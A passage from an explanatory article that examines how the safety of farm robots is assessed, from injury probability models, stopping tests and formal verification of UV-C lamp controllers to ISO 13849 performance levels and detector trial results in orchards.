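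The exemption also depends on the robot correctly identifying its own row and the person's row. Some of the University of Lincoln's later work helps with this. *Agricultural Robot Navigation* describes software, tested in a strawberry polytunnel, that recognises the tunnel's structures, estimates where the drivable space ends and keeps correcting the robot's path. *Agri-OpenCore* reports that a team at a commercial farm in May 2025 took less than an hour to map the site as a network of points and connecting routes. Neither piece of work tested whether a robot detects people, but a robot with a poor map could apply the wrong rule to someone it had detected correctly.

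### Good detection is not enough

Guevara and colleagues then asked which failures would matter most. They modelled each job as a limited set of states, such as "picker close and detected" or "picker injured", with a probability for each move between states. A program calculated the chance of ending in an injury. They varied the probabilities to see how much that chance depended on each component and on human error, which many earlier models of this kind left out.

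They found that, in some of the scenarios, a robot with a robust system for perceiving people could still harm those without proper training. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 people walk near a moving robot that detects 99% of them. It misses 10 and perhaps hits one of them, while the rest step aside. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 are visitors who step out in front of it, within its stopping distance, and that half of them jump clear. The robot hits the other 10, although it detected nearly all of them. A perfect detector would prevent one of the 11 collisions.

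Guevara and colleagues make clear that their study is theoretical. It shows how injuries depend on failure rates, but measuring those rates, such as how often a picker in the eighth hour of a shift steps in front of the robot, would require observation on farms. The model can run with any rates, so its output is only as accurate as the rates entered.

Still, if training does as much as detection to prevent injuries, the safety case should cover the quality of the training and how many people on site have had it, as well as the sensors. Keeping workers trained may be particularly hard on strawberry farms. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board describes fruit production as heavily reliant on migrant workers. Many of them come for a season, so a farm may have to train a largely new crew every spring, and replacements whenever somebody leaves. To benefit from a robot's warnings,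 workers need to know what its beacon colours mean and understand the language of any spoken messages.

### Trials with people

Researchers tested Thorvald among pickers before it could operate on its own. The review *Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes a trial in open strawberry fields and a polytunnel in which an on-site operator drove the robot by remote control. When pickers asked for the robot, the operator drove it to them, let them load their full crates and took the fruit to storage. This is a reasonable way to learn whether pickers like the service and where they want the robot to stop, but it can't show whether the robot is safe, because the operator handled detection and braking.

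Guevara and colleagues credit a separate group, Mayoral and co-workers, with some of the first work on a safety module for an open-field robot. The module brakes a grass-cutting Thorvald according to how risky an encounter is. Mayoral's group tested it on a simulated Thorvald. A simulation can repeat an encounter thousands of times without endangering anyone, but the simulated people behave only in ways the programmer anticipated.

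The MeSAPro team added human detection to the second version of its safety system, ran it on hardware with Thorvald's ordinary navigation software, and published a video. *Implementation of a human‐aware robot navigation module for cooperative soft‐fruit harvesting operations* (Guevara, Hanheide and Parsons, 2024) gives the full technical account. A buyer can't tell from the video alone how many people the system would miss over several weeks.

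The Lincoln group has since studied how pickers feel about the robot. In *Robot-assisted fruit harvesting*, Guevara, Wariyapperuma and colleagues (2024) ran real-world experiments on what pickers prefer and need, and assessed the usability of existing technology and ideas for the future. They call it one of the first such studies with actual pickers, which suggests that researchers often use students and colleagues instead. They worry that pickers may find meeting a robot for the first time stressful, and that a robot that causes enough stress becomes a burden instead of a help. Their main remedy is clear communication, so the beacons and speakers also serve to reduce stress.

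Pickers' stress when they first meet a robot is worth measuring, but it may not predict how they feel for the rest of the season. It could fade within days, or give way to irritation if the robot keeps stopping for no reason beside someone whose pay depends on how much they pick. Researchers would have to question the same pickers repeatedly over weeks to find out which happens.

Trust is harder to interpret because more of it isn't always safer. A picker who trusts the robot too little wastes time watching it, while one who trusts it too much stops looking and relies entirely on a detector that will sometimes fail. People's trust should match the robot's actual reliability, and a questionnaire alone can't establish whether it does. Surveys of acceptance, such as Grant, Huang and colleagues' *Investigating robot acceptance in UK agriculture*, which Guevara also co-wrote, can't establish this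 either. They can explain why farms do or don't adopt robots, but they don't show whether the robots are safe.

Pickers also have concerns that a hazard analysis would miss. Another group interviewed farm workers in Britain about privacy, fairness and inclusivity as well as safety. STAI CDT's *Muhammad Malik Explores Worker Perspectives on Agricultural Robots* (2025), an article from a doctoral training centre, quotes one of the researchers as saying that these workers, many of them migrants or seasonal labourers, are rarely heard when engineers design the machines. *Harvesting Perspectives* (2025), the resulting paper, includes workers' ideas for robots that help in emergencies and respect privacy. These two aims conflict a little, because a robot that tracks every picker's location so it can call for help when one collapses could also let a manager monitor breaks.

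Saga Robotics was a partner in the project, which also raises a question about the independence of the research. Marc Hanheide, who co-authored the injury model, the navigation module and the usability study, disclosed in an article by Rose, Hanheide and Pearson that he owns shares in the company. Developers normally do the first safety work on their own robots, and the finding that good perception may not protect untrained people would not help the company sell them. But a regulator would want somebody else to repeat the tests.

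### Lincoln's stopping tests of 2025

The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) aims to develop tests that others can repeat. The University of Lincoln's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025) lists the network's members as the university, Harper Adams University, the UK Agri-Tech Centre and the Manufacturing Technology Centre. In September 2025, the university invited robot makers to its Riseholme campus to try nine sample tests, with small prizes for robots that passed. Three of the tests concern people, and a robot has to pass them in order.

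In the first test, ARRNet's *HRI: Off-line Detection and Tracking Tests* (2025), the maker runs its detection software without a robot, on recorded images in which people have already marked every human. Testers score the software on precision and recall, the measures that the crash-prediction researchers used for TerraSentia. They can also count how often it confuses one person with another. In the second test, ARRNet's *HRI: Live Detection Tests* (2025), the robot stands still while adults walk past or stand in front of it. They wear light, dark or high-visibility clothes, carry trays or boxes, and sometimes stand partly hidden. The robot signals each detection, and an observer records the results.

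The robot drives only in the third test, ARRNet's *Safety: Stopping and Collision Avoidance Tests* (2025), which uses dummies, trolleys and cardboard boxes as obstacles instead of people. The robot travels at 0.5 to 1 metre per second along a path 10 to 20 metres long. To pass, it must detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, begin to respond within half a second of detecting it, stay at least 30 centimetres away and never collide. The order of the tests is sensible because nobody stands in front of a moving robot at any stage.

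The pass criteria are much weaker than the design of the tests. A robot must pass the first two tests to go on, but ARRNet sets no minimum score for either. It gives 90% precision and recall on the recorded images as an example and lets each project set its own target. A recall of 90% could mean that the software misses each person in an occasional frame, which hardly matters, or that it never detects the one picker in ten who is crouching.

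For the driving test, ARRNet asks for at least five repeats of each trial. To reach 95% in five repeats, a robot must detect the dummy every time, and a robot that misses 20% of dummies on average would do that about a third of the time. Testers would need 59 trials without a miss to show with reasonable confidence that a robot detects at least 95% of dummies.

The test conditions are also easier than those on a farm. A moving dummy enters the robot's path five seconds before the robot arrives, when the two are between 2.5 and 5 metres apart. The test therefore omits the difficult case, a picker who steps out two metres ahead. A dummy that keeps crossing at the top test speed of one metre per second will have left even a four-metre-wide path before the robot arrives. The dummies represent standing adults between 1.6 and 1.8 metres tall, whereas the French tests described earlier include a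 child lying on the ground. The light is between 100 and 1,000 lux, while ordinary daylight is often above 10,000, so the test leaves out the glare that spoils camera images.

The 30-centimetre clearance is inconsistent with MeSAPro's own rule. A robot that halts 30 centimetres from a dummy passes the test, although it is then inside the intimate zone and 90 centimetres closer than Guevara and colleagues would permit. Perhaps a test for all kinds of small farm robot has to be more lenient than a rule for one of them, but a picker would notice the difference.

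ARRNet asks testers to record false detections, but a robot can pass with any number of them. The tests are early versions, and the network was collecting comments on them at the event, so some of this may change.

### How many encounters a season contains

A tray-carrying robot meets people far more often than most field robots do. If one robot serves ten pickers, and each picker fills four trays an hour over an eight-hour day, the robot makes 320 collections a day. If it only just met the 95% standard in real encounters, it would fail to detect a picker 16 times a day. Few of these failures would hurt anyone, since the picker has called the robot and expects it, but no farm would knowingly accept 16 a day.

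Ruling out a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters, which this robot would have in under ten working days. A trial of a few weeks on one farm could therefore produce better evidence about detection than any number of demonstrations.

The trial would need its own cameras, because a robot that fails to detect a picker won't log the encounter. The trial would also need to include different pickers and conditions. Three thousand encounters with the same ten people, in the same clothes and the same fortnight of June, would provide little evidence of how the robot would perform around a new crew in September, when the plants are bigger, the sun is lower and half the pickers have never seen the robot before.

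## A vineyard and strawberry robot checked with a probability model

A Thorvald that treats mildew encounters far fewer people than one that collects trays, because it works at night. Powdery mildew is a fungus that damages strawberries and grapes. Growers usually spray against it, but the robot carries lamps past the plants about once a week. The lamps emit UV-C, the shortest-wavelength ultraviolet light, which damages the fungus's DNA. AgFunderNews' *Castoro Cellars deploys Saga Robotics' UV-C bots across 600 organic acres* explains that sunlight triggers a repair mechanism in the fungus, so the treatment works better in the dark.

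Mustafa Adam and David Anisi, of the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, have used this job to try out formal verification, the checking of mathematical models, which the MeSAPro team also planned to use. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, a 2023 conference paper they wrote with colleagues at the University of York and one at Saga Robotics, estimates how likely the lamps are to injure someone. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (robots and autonomous systems), by Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), covers the software that has to switch the lamps off in time.

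### Light that injures at a distance

UV-C can injure eyes and skin without contact, so a robot that stops beside someone can still harm them if its lamps stay on. The harm depends on the distance from the lamp and the length of the exposure. A protective stop therefore has to cut the lamps as well as the motors.

Slowing down has a similar drawback. The Crush (2020) quotes a researcher whose robot drives at 2.9 kilometres per hour (0.8 metres per second) to give the vines 100 joules per square metre. At half that speed, the vines get twice the dose, and so does anyone standing beside the row. If the bank of lamps is one metre long, each leaf gets its dose in about 1.2 seconds. A robot that stood still for a minute with its lamps on would give the nearest leaves almost 50 times that dose.

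The 2023 paper divides the robot's surroundings into three zones. In the red zone, up to 3 metres away, the light may cause harm. The yellow zone runs from 3 to 7 metres, and the green zone lies beyond that. The raspberry robot described earlier had to detect an approaching picker from 3.25 metres away to avoid touching them. A person at that distance is 25 centimetres from the red zone, so a robot carrying lamps must detect people much earlier.

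Thorvald has three layers of protection: lights and sounds that warn people, sensors that detect them, and bumpers and emergency stop buttons. The bumpers and buttons do little to protect people from ultraviolet light, because a bumper reacts only on contact and anyone who walks up to press a button has already entered the red zone.

### Multiplying the chances by hand

A small example with invented numbers shows the basic calculation. Suppose that a person is in the robot's path at one row change in 50, that the detector misses one such person in ten, and that one in four of the people it misses fails to move away. The chance of an injury at any one row change is

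0.02 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. A robot that changes rows 40 times a night would injure someone about every 50 nights.

The owner could buy a better detector that misses only one person in 100, which would cut the chance to one in 20,000. A louder siren that halved the share of people who fail to move would cut it to one in 4,000. The detector reduces the chance more only because the example improves it tenfold and the siren twofold. A siren that left only one person in 40 in place would also cut the chance to one in 20,000.

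Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the events before it. "One in four" has to be the share among people the detector missed, who may well differ from people in general. The calculation also leaves out time. A real person may hesitate, retreat and come back, and the detector gets several chances to find them.

### From a hazard list to three state machines

The team took its hazards from the MeSAPro analysis, which lists a situation, a possible failure, its effect, a severity and a likelihood for each entry. Analysts place each entry on a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, and use the entry's position to decide whether they have to reduce the risk.

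The team chose entry F-G5, in which a worker approaches from the side while the robot is at the end of a row. The robot detects the worker only at less than 3.6 metres and switches off its ultraviolet light too late. In the analysis, the severity is critical and the occurrence is probable. A detector can't make ultraviolet light less harmful, so the team looked for ways to make the encounter at least ten times less likely.

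They then modelled the encounter with three state machines, each of which is a list of states and the permitted moves between them:

- The person is out of range or in the green, yellow or red zone.
- The robot is moving along a row, changing rows or paused. It spends about ten times as long in the rows as between them, and it pauses if the detector reports someone in the green or yellow zone.
- The detector reports nobody, a person in the green zone or a person in the yellow zone.

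Each machine can move only when a shared clock ticks, and together the machines form a discrete-time Markov chain. Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, define such a chain as a set of states with a probability for every move, where the probabilities of the moves out of each state add up to 1. The next state depends only on the present one.

Ye, who also worked on the 2023 paper, and Woodcock report that the team first tried to write this model directly in the language of PRISM, the program that analyses it. They found it hard to represent three parties that each move at their own pace, and they had to rely on somebody to keep the code consistent with the design diagrams. So they drew the machines in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and used RoboTool to translate the diagrams into PRISM code. An engineer who changes a diagram can now generate new code without knowing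 PRISM, though a mistake in the translator would affect every model.

### Questions for PRISM

PRISM is a probabilistic model checker. It calculates the probability of an outcome by working through all the states a model can reach. A simulation of 1,000 encounters would probably miss an event with a probability of one in 10,000, but PRISM accounts for that event if the model includes it.

The main question, slightly simplified, was

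P=? [ F (person in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t) ].

"P=?" means "what is the probability", "F" means "at some point", and "∧" means "and". The last condition fixes the time, so the result is the probability that a person is in the red zone during a row change at tick t. Ye and Woodcock describe twelve scenarios, with 19 values of t for each. RoboTool ran 229 checks in a few minutes. One of them confirmed that the model cannot deadlock, meaning reach a state with no way out.

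This definition of an injury is pessimistic because it counts even a moment at the edge of the red zone, which might do no harm. It is also optimistic, because it does not count a person in the red zone while the robot is treating a row, which the robot does most of the time. It also counts a paused robot as harmless, which is true only if the lamps go off when it pauses.

### A better detector or more careful people

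The team described people by how likely they are to come closer. The table gives the assumed probability of entering each zone from the one outside it.

| Person | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate: determined to reach the robot, perhaps from curiosity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less aware: doesn't know the risk but is cautious about coming close | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aware: knows the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

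They combined these people with three detectors. The last column compares the probability of injury with that for no detector.

| Detector | Detects in green | Detects in yellow | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0 | 0 | None |
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.7 | 10 times |
| High-performance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 times |

The probability of injury was above 0.1 with no working detector and above 0.01 with a normal detector. More awareness lowered the probability in every case, but the team concluded that awareness alone could not make the risk acceptable.

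These probabilities are for an encounter in which somebody may be walking up to the robot. They don't include the chance that anyone is in the field at all, so the high figure for a robot without a detector is less alarming than it looks. For a deliberate person and no detector, the result probably reflects little more than the robot's timetable, because such a person reaches the red zone within a few ticks and mostly stays there, while the robot spends roughly a tenth of its time changing rows.

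The paper translates the reductions into safety integrity levels, the four levels defined in IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. Each level requires a probability of failure ten times lower than the level below it. A tenfold reduction corresponds to level 1 and a hundredfold reduction to level 2. This is useful as a design target, but a claim to level 2 would also need evidence about how engineers built and tested the hardware and software.

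The comparison between detectors and awareness is weaker than it seems, for the same reason as in the toy example. The team varied the detector from missing everyone to missing 1% of people, but varied the chance of taking the last step into the red zone only from 100% to 30%. An aware person who walks straight towards the robot has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5% chance of reaching the red zone, and the model lets people who hold back decide again at later ticks. Thirty percent is high for someone who knows that the light can damage their eyes. If good training reduced it to 3%, awareness might be about as effective as a fairly good detector.

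The model also doesn't represent warnings separately. The team assumed that the approach probabilities already included their effect, so the model can't show how much a louder siren would help. It supports spending money on a good detector, but gives much less reason to spend less on warnings and training.

### From hazards to a controller

Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro place this kind of model near the start of a longer workflow. Engineers describe the job, list the hazards and estimate the risks. They then choose responses, use the probability model to find out how reliable those responses must be, and write the safety requirements. They design a safety controller, the software that decides when to sound an alarm, slow down, stop or switch off the lamps. They check the design before anyone writes the final code, test the result in a laboratory and outdoors, and keep checking it on the working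 robot. When something fails, they return to the stage that caused it.

The controller has five requirements, which fit into a small table.

| Person detected | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Sound an alert | Sound an alert and slow down | Lamps off and stop |
| Untrained | Sound an alert and slow down | Lamps off and stop | Lamps off and stop |

Adam and colleagues wanted responses proportionate to the risk, because needless stops waste energy and time and make people trust the robot less. If the zones have the same distances as in the 2023 paper, these rules are more lenient than MeSAPro's, which stopped the robot for anyone within 7 metres. The robot would now alert a trained worker 4 metres away and slow down, but keep its lamps on. Slowing down reduces the danger of a collision, but the lamps then take longer to pass the worker.

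The rules also require the detector to distinguish trained people from untrained ones. A farm might use coloured vests for this, but the robot would then treat a visitor in a borrowed vest as trained.

### What the proof covers

The team drew the controller in RoboChart as four parts that run at the same time. One receives each detection and passes it to the other three, which control the lamps, the speed and the sound. Such software can fail when messages arrive in an unexpected order, and testing may never produce that order.

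A model checker called FDR looks for such failures. It works with CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that run in parallel and exchange messages. Adam and colleagues used a timed version of CSP to write all five requirements as one process, in which the right response has to follow each detection within two time units. FDR then checked whether the requirements allow every timed sequence of events that the controller model can produce. Unlike PRISM, FDR gives a yes or no answer, and if the answer is no, it produces a counterexample. This might be a sequence in which an untrained person enters the yellow zone, the robot stops, and the lamps are still on after two time units.

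FDR found no counterexample. It also confirmed that the controller cannot deadlock and that the same detection always leads to the same response. The checks took a few seconds because the model is small.

So the check found no design faults. The example therefore doesn't demonstrate that the method finds design problems early, which Adam and colleagues present as a benefit, though it may well do so. A more convincing test would be to put a few deliberate mistakes into the controller and count how many FDR caught.

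The result also depends on the length of a time unit. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second towards a robot driving at 0.8 metres per second crosses the four-metre yellow zone in about 1.7 seconds. If a time unit were one second, the controller could meet its deadline and still switch off the lamps after the person had reached the red zone. The unit has to be shorter than about 0.87 seconds, and shorter still to allow for detection time.

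The FDR check also relied on the assumption that detections arrive at least one time unit apart. That is reasonable for one person, but the check did not cover two people stepping out from behind the plants together.

### Checking the robot while it runs

A proof about a diagram doesn't guarantee that the robot's code behaves like the diagram, or that a computer won't crash mid-row. The workflow therefore includes runtime verification, in which small programs called monitors compare the robot's behaviour with its requirements as it works.

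Engineers write a requirement in restricted English, and the tool FRET turns it into a formal specification. Ogma, a NASA tool, generates the monitor's code from the specification, and the engineers install the monitor alongside the robot's other software. If the detector has reported an untrained person in the yellow zone and the lamps are still on after the deadline, the monitor can halt the robot or put it in another safe state. The monitor would catch a crashed lamp controller, which the design check could not. Adam and colleagues cite a review by Anisi and others in which only 8% of the relevant papers combined checks before deployment with checks on the running robot.

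The 2025 paper leaves predictive monitors, which act before a requirement fails, to future work. Science Norway's *How agricultural robots can revolutionise sustainable farming*, an opinion article about the Norwegian group's approach, describes such monitors as part of the group's work. The monitors estimate whether the robot is nearing a state from which it can no longer keep a safety rule. For example, a monitor could switch off the lamps while a fast-walking person is still well outside the red zone.

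Neither kind of monitor helps when the detector misses a person, because all five requirements apply only after a detection. If the detector reports nobody, the controller does not respond, the monitors find no violation, and the lamps stay on, even though the proof is still correct.

### Where the probabilities come from

The safety of someone near the lamps therefore depends heavily on the detector. In the 2023 paper, the numbers for the detector and for people's behaviour are assumptions that the team chose to represent plausible cases, not measurements from a farm. This is normal at the concept stage, when there may be no finished robot to measure. The model can still help engineers compare designs, but it can't establish how many people a robot will injure.

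The second paper's only measured figure comes from indoor laboratory tests, where the team's detector, built from a camera and a widely used image-recognition network, classified 94% of images correctly. Adam and colleagues compare this with a threshold of 70% from the concept study, but 70% was the normal detector's figure for the yellow zone, and that detector reduced the risk only tenfold. The hundredfold reduction assumed 99% in both zones, and a detector that is 94% accurate makes six times as many errors as one that is 99% accurate.

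The 94% also differs from the PRISM model's input, which is the chance that the detector finds a person several metres away during one clock tick. In real use the person would be among leaves, in the dark, perhaps near bright lamps. The team did take the robot into a polytunnel for a simulated ultraviolet treatment, which is a better setting, but an indoor accuracy score can't be used as the detection rate there. As Science Norway points out, a learned detector can give wrong results with high confidence, and it can get worse when the light, weather or crop changes.

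### Failures that come together

Even accurate averages could give the wrong answer if failures are correlated, meaning that one makes another more likely. Suppose the high-performance detector has one chance to find a person in the green zone and another in the yellow zone. If the two are independent, it misses both times with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 approaches. (The full model is more complicated, so this multiplication doesn't reproduce its results.)

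Now suppose the detector is perfect when its lens is clean, but the lens is dirty one night in 50 and the detector then misses half the people. Its average miss rate is still 1%. The chance of missing the same person twice is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200, which is 50 times as high as if the misses were independent.

Correlated misses affect a poor detector less than the good one, which the team recommends paying for. The normal detector misses 60% of people in the green zone and 30% in the yellow zone, or 18% in both if the misses are independent. However strongly the misses are correlated, that last figure can't exceed 30%.

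The 2023 model cannot represent a dirty lens because the next state depends only on the present one, and the lens isn't part of the state. PRISM could handle a version with "lens clean" and "lens dirty" as extra states, but the team would then need to know how often lenses get dirty and how well the detector works with a dirty one.

The detector's failures may also coincide with the person's. In the toy example, let one person in ten be crouching with their back to the robot. The detector misses 82% of these people and 2% of everyone else, which is still 10% overall. Of the crouching people, 88% fail to move away, compared with 18% of the others, which is still one in four overall. The chance of injury at a row change is now

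0.02 × (0.1 × 0.82 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.18) ≈ 0.0015,

or about one in 660 instead of one in 2,000.

The controller in the second paper has this kind of correlation by design. It sounds the alert only after a detection, so anyone the detector misses gets no alert. A beacon that flashes whenever the lamps are on would be cruder, but it would still work if the camera failed.

### Night work in California

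Saga Robotics already does this job commercially. Wine Industry Advisor's *Castoro Cellars and Saga Robotics Expand "Farming with Light™" to 600 Acres* (2026) is a joint announcement that Castoro, an organic winegrower, will use Thorvald on more than 600 acres (about 240 hectares) after three years of working with it. The robots treat the vines autonomously through the night. Saga Robotics reports a California total of around 2,500 acres this season, and it also treats about 30% of Britain's tabletop strawberries.

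A smaller pilot began in 2026 at Bonterra, another organic grower, in Mendocino County. Saga Robotics' *Bonterra Organic Estates Pilots Autonomous "Farming with Light" Technology* (2026) describes six robots on about 200 acres (81 hectares), each weighing 900 pounds (408 kilograms). AgFunderNews puts the weight at 800 pounds, compared with 10,000 to 15,000 pounds for a tractor and sprayer. Although the robot is much lighter than a tractor and sprayer, a 408-kilogram machine moving at 0.8 metres per second still has about 130 joules of kinetic energy, nearly as much as the raspberry robot.

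The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that a person in the field currently controls the equipment. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, distinguishes this from merely having no driver. The person can step in when something goes wrong, but is also the one the robots are most likely to meet. The legal status of night work in empty vineyards is unsettled. The Castoro announcement covers disease control and acreage, but gives no figures for attendance, stops or encounters with people.

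Having few people in the vineyard may prevent more injuries than any of the design options in the 2023 paper. If Bonterra's rows are 2.5 metres apart and 200 metres long, its 81 hectares contain about 324 kilometres of row, and the six robots change rows about 1,600 times per full treatment. Twenty weekly treatments would require about 32,000 row changes a season. The toy example's figures, which put a person in the path at one change in 50, would give 16 injuries a season. If a person were in the path at only one change in 10,000, with the other figures unchanged, there would be about one injury every 12 years.

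That estimate depends on the vineyard staying empty, which nobody can check by inspecting the robot. A farm could close gates, put up signs and tell its night crew which blocks the robots are treating. It would still have to allow for a worker coming back to fetch a phone, and for the harvest season, when crews may be picking at night while the robots are still treating the vines.

The use in California doesn't directly test the two papers' models either. Adam and colleagues put their controller on a Thorvald, but they don't report that Saga's commercial machines run it. An accident-free season in empty rows would also be weak evidence of how well any controller responds to people.

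In AgFunderNews' *Saga Robotics bets big on US vineyards with new GM*, the company's founder says growers tend to start with 10 to 20 hectares, then treat perhaps half the farm in the second season and all of it in the third. At each stage, growers could record how often anyone comes within 7 metres, how far away people are when the detector first reports them, and how long the lamps then stay on. These measurements would let the modellers replace some of their assumptions. Castoro plans to share data from its three years with other growers at demonstration days.

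## An orchard robot built to a general machine safety standard

Some farm robots have to be heavy. *Design and testing of a heavy-duty platform for autonomous navigation* (Jones, Bell and colleagues, 2019) describes the Autonomous Multipurpose Mobile Platform (AMMP), a New Zealand robot for kiwifruit orchards that can carry up to 1,000 kilograms of equipment. It weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and can travel at 3 metres per second. At that weight and speed, it has about 8,600 joules of kinetic energy, 57 times as much as the raspberry robot described earlier.

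The universities of Auckland and Waikato developed the AMMP with the company Robotics Plus and the research institute Plant & Food Research, in a project that began in 2014. They planned to fit it with pollen sprayers in spring and picking arms in autumn. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, a doctoral thesis by Jamie Bell of the Auckland team, covers the AMMP's safety and many of its trials. The thesis dates from 2019 but appeared online in 2025. The harvesting trials ran from 2016 to 2018.

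### No farm standard to follow

Kiwifruit vines grow across an overhead frame, and the AMMP drives underneath, between posts and trunks. The ground may be muddy or slippery with fallen fruit, weeds grow up to 0.8 metres high, and branches hang down from the canopy. Safety systems for industrial carts were inadequate for these conditions, and no farm-robot standard existed when the project began. ISO 18497, which covers highly automated farm machines, came out in 2018 and also calls for a risk assessment. Practice was still unsettled in 2020, when three Australian crop research bodies funded *Review of Technologies, Regulations and Operating Standards* (Baillie, Torrance and colleagues, 2020) to help prepare a code of practice.

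ISO 13849-1, the general standard that the team used instead, covers the safety-related parts of control systems. It can't list the hazards of an orchard, so engineers have to describe the machine and its surroundings, identify the hazards and estimate the risk themselves. The estimated risk determines the performance level required for each safety function, from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding).

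### From three answers to a level

Bell identified two dangerous situations: a person is in the robot's path, or the robot leaves its path and drives towards a person. Both could end in a collision, so the assessment treats them as one hazard. The safety function examined here is meant to stop the AMMP before it touches someone.

Engineers using the standard's risk graph combine three judgements: whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or frequently, and whether they could avoid harm once the danger arose.

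| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | d | e |

For the project's trials, Bell rated the injury as serious because the robot could crush someone, and exposure as frequent because at least one person would be within 30 metres. Bell rated avoidance as possible because the robot was fairly slow, people would naturally keep their distance, and they could escape in several directions between the posts. These ratings give level d.

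For commercial use, only the answer on avoidance changed. It became "scarcely possible", which raised the required level from d to e. Untrained people might walk up to the robot out of curiosity, without knowing how it drives or what to do if it came towards them, and it might have less supervision. A farm could bring the requirement back down to d by keeping people out of the orchard most of the time, and Bell recommended that the developers seriously consider limiting exposure.

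The graph is useful because engineers have to write down their reasons, but the answers are coarse. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a seasonal picker can avoid the AMMP, which would change the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten.

### What the level demands of the hardware

To stop for a person, the AMMP needs a working sensor, a processor that interprets its data, a safety controller that orders the stop, and a circuit that cuts the drive and applies the brakes. A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves the robot unable to stop when it should. A failure that halts the robot is a nuisance, but it doesn't count as dangerous.

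Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level e less than one per ten million hours. For a fleet of 100 robots each working 1,000 hours a year, the limit would be about one such failure every ten years at level d and about one every century at level e.

One set of parts is unlikely to be that reliable. Suppose that a lidar and its electronics fail dangerously once in 30 years of continuous running, or 3.8 times per million hours. This is only good enough for level b. Now add an equally reliable camera channel that can stop the robot by itself, and let the system check both channels every ten hours. The chance that both fail independently between two checks is

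(3.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 10)² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹,

which is negligible. But some causes disable both channels at once, such as a shared power supply. If 2% of failures are of this kind, the robot loses its ability to stop about 0.08 times per million hours, just within the limit for level e. If 20% are, the rate is 0.8 and the system only reaches level d.

This simplified calculation shows why the standard covers the structure of the system as well as the quality of its parts. Bell favoured a Category 3 structure, in which two channels monitor each other and no single fault can disable the safety function. Level e usually requires Category 4, in which the system must also detect faults before they accumulate.

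More sensors don't automatically provide this. Bell discusses a driverless tractor, built to an earlier edition of the standard, that had a lidar, a bumper and a pair of cameras but did not use them as separate channels that checked each other. Another orchard machine used its lidar both alone and together with cameras, so every channel depended on the lidar and one fault in it could disable them all.

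### The safety system part by part

The thesis proposes an architecture to meet these demands, but the project tested only parts of it. One lidar program looks for the reflective strips on high-visibility vests, which everyone near the AMMP had to wear. A second program stops the robot if enough laser points fall inside a set volume, whatever the object is. Both are simple enough to run on a microcontroller, a small and fairly dependable computer. A third program groups laser points into objects, and a neural network classifies each object as a person or not.

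The camera channel runs on a separate computer. A network marks people and drivable ground in the image, and a pair of cameras measures how far away the people are. If one camera fails, the system can still check whether a person overlaps the drivable ground in the other camera's image. Bell also suggested building the lidar and camera networks with different software, so that one bug would be less likely to affect both.

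All these programs send their results to a safety controller rated at level e, which also handles bumpers, radar, emergency stop buttons and wireless emergency stops. The rating does not cover the sensors and brakes connected to the controller. The channels also check each other. If the cameras detect a person within 4 metres but the lidar finds no vest, either the person isn't wearing one or the lidar has a problem, and the robot can stop in both cases. The system also includes lights, sirens and controlled access to the orchard.

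Speed matters as much as any of these parts. At 1.4 metres per second, the project's target for autonomous driving, the AMMP stopped within 1.4 metres. Assuming a half-second reaction time, it took as long to stop as the raspberry robot and would have to detect an approaching picker from 3.65 metres away. At its top speed, with the same reaction time and braking, it would have to detect even a stationary person from about 4.7 metres away.

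The vest detector can't guarantee detection at that distance. Neighbouring laser beams are 0.8 degrees apart, so beyond about 3.6 metres a five-centimetre strip can fall between them. The detector is just adequate at 1.4 metres per second and inadequate at 3. Route files for the navigation software set lower speeds, such as 0.3 metres per second at row ends, but a setting in ordinary software is not a safety function unless an independent system checks the actual speed.

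### What the detectors did in orchards

The vest detector had the best results. In 50 attempts, people in vests walked up to the AMMP while it was stationary or threw vests at it while it was moving, and it made an emergency stop every time. In a separate set of 863 labelled examples at distances of 1 to 8 metres, the detector found every vest within 4 metres, but its detection rate was lower beyond that.

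The detector also produced no false alarms in more than 20,000 lidar frames from a drive around an orchard. Bell had thought steel beams, wires or wet surfaces might cause some. Leaves close to the lidar came near the threshold but did not cross it. If the lidar ran at the ten frames per second used for navigation, 20,000 frames would cover only 33 minutes of driving. A detector that averaged one false alarm every 11 minutes would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in that time.

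The survey covered only reflective material, so it doesn't show how often branches, grass or slopes would stop the complete system. The program that stops for any object is more likely to stop for them, because hanging branches, tall weeds or the ground ahead at a change in slope could enter its stopping volume. A smaller volume would reduce these false stops but leave less room to brake for a person. The navigation software once registered the end of a row by mistake because the lidar was wet with rain and covered in leaves. Bell then changed the software to require five consecutive readings before registering that the robot had left a row.

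The networks that look for people without relying on vests made many more mistakes.

| Detector | People detected | People missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, distance only | 642 | 77 | 101 |
| Lidar, distance and brightness | 598 | 126 | 11 |
| Camera | 267 | 18 | 2 |
| Camera, people on drivable ground | 201 | 14 | 4 |

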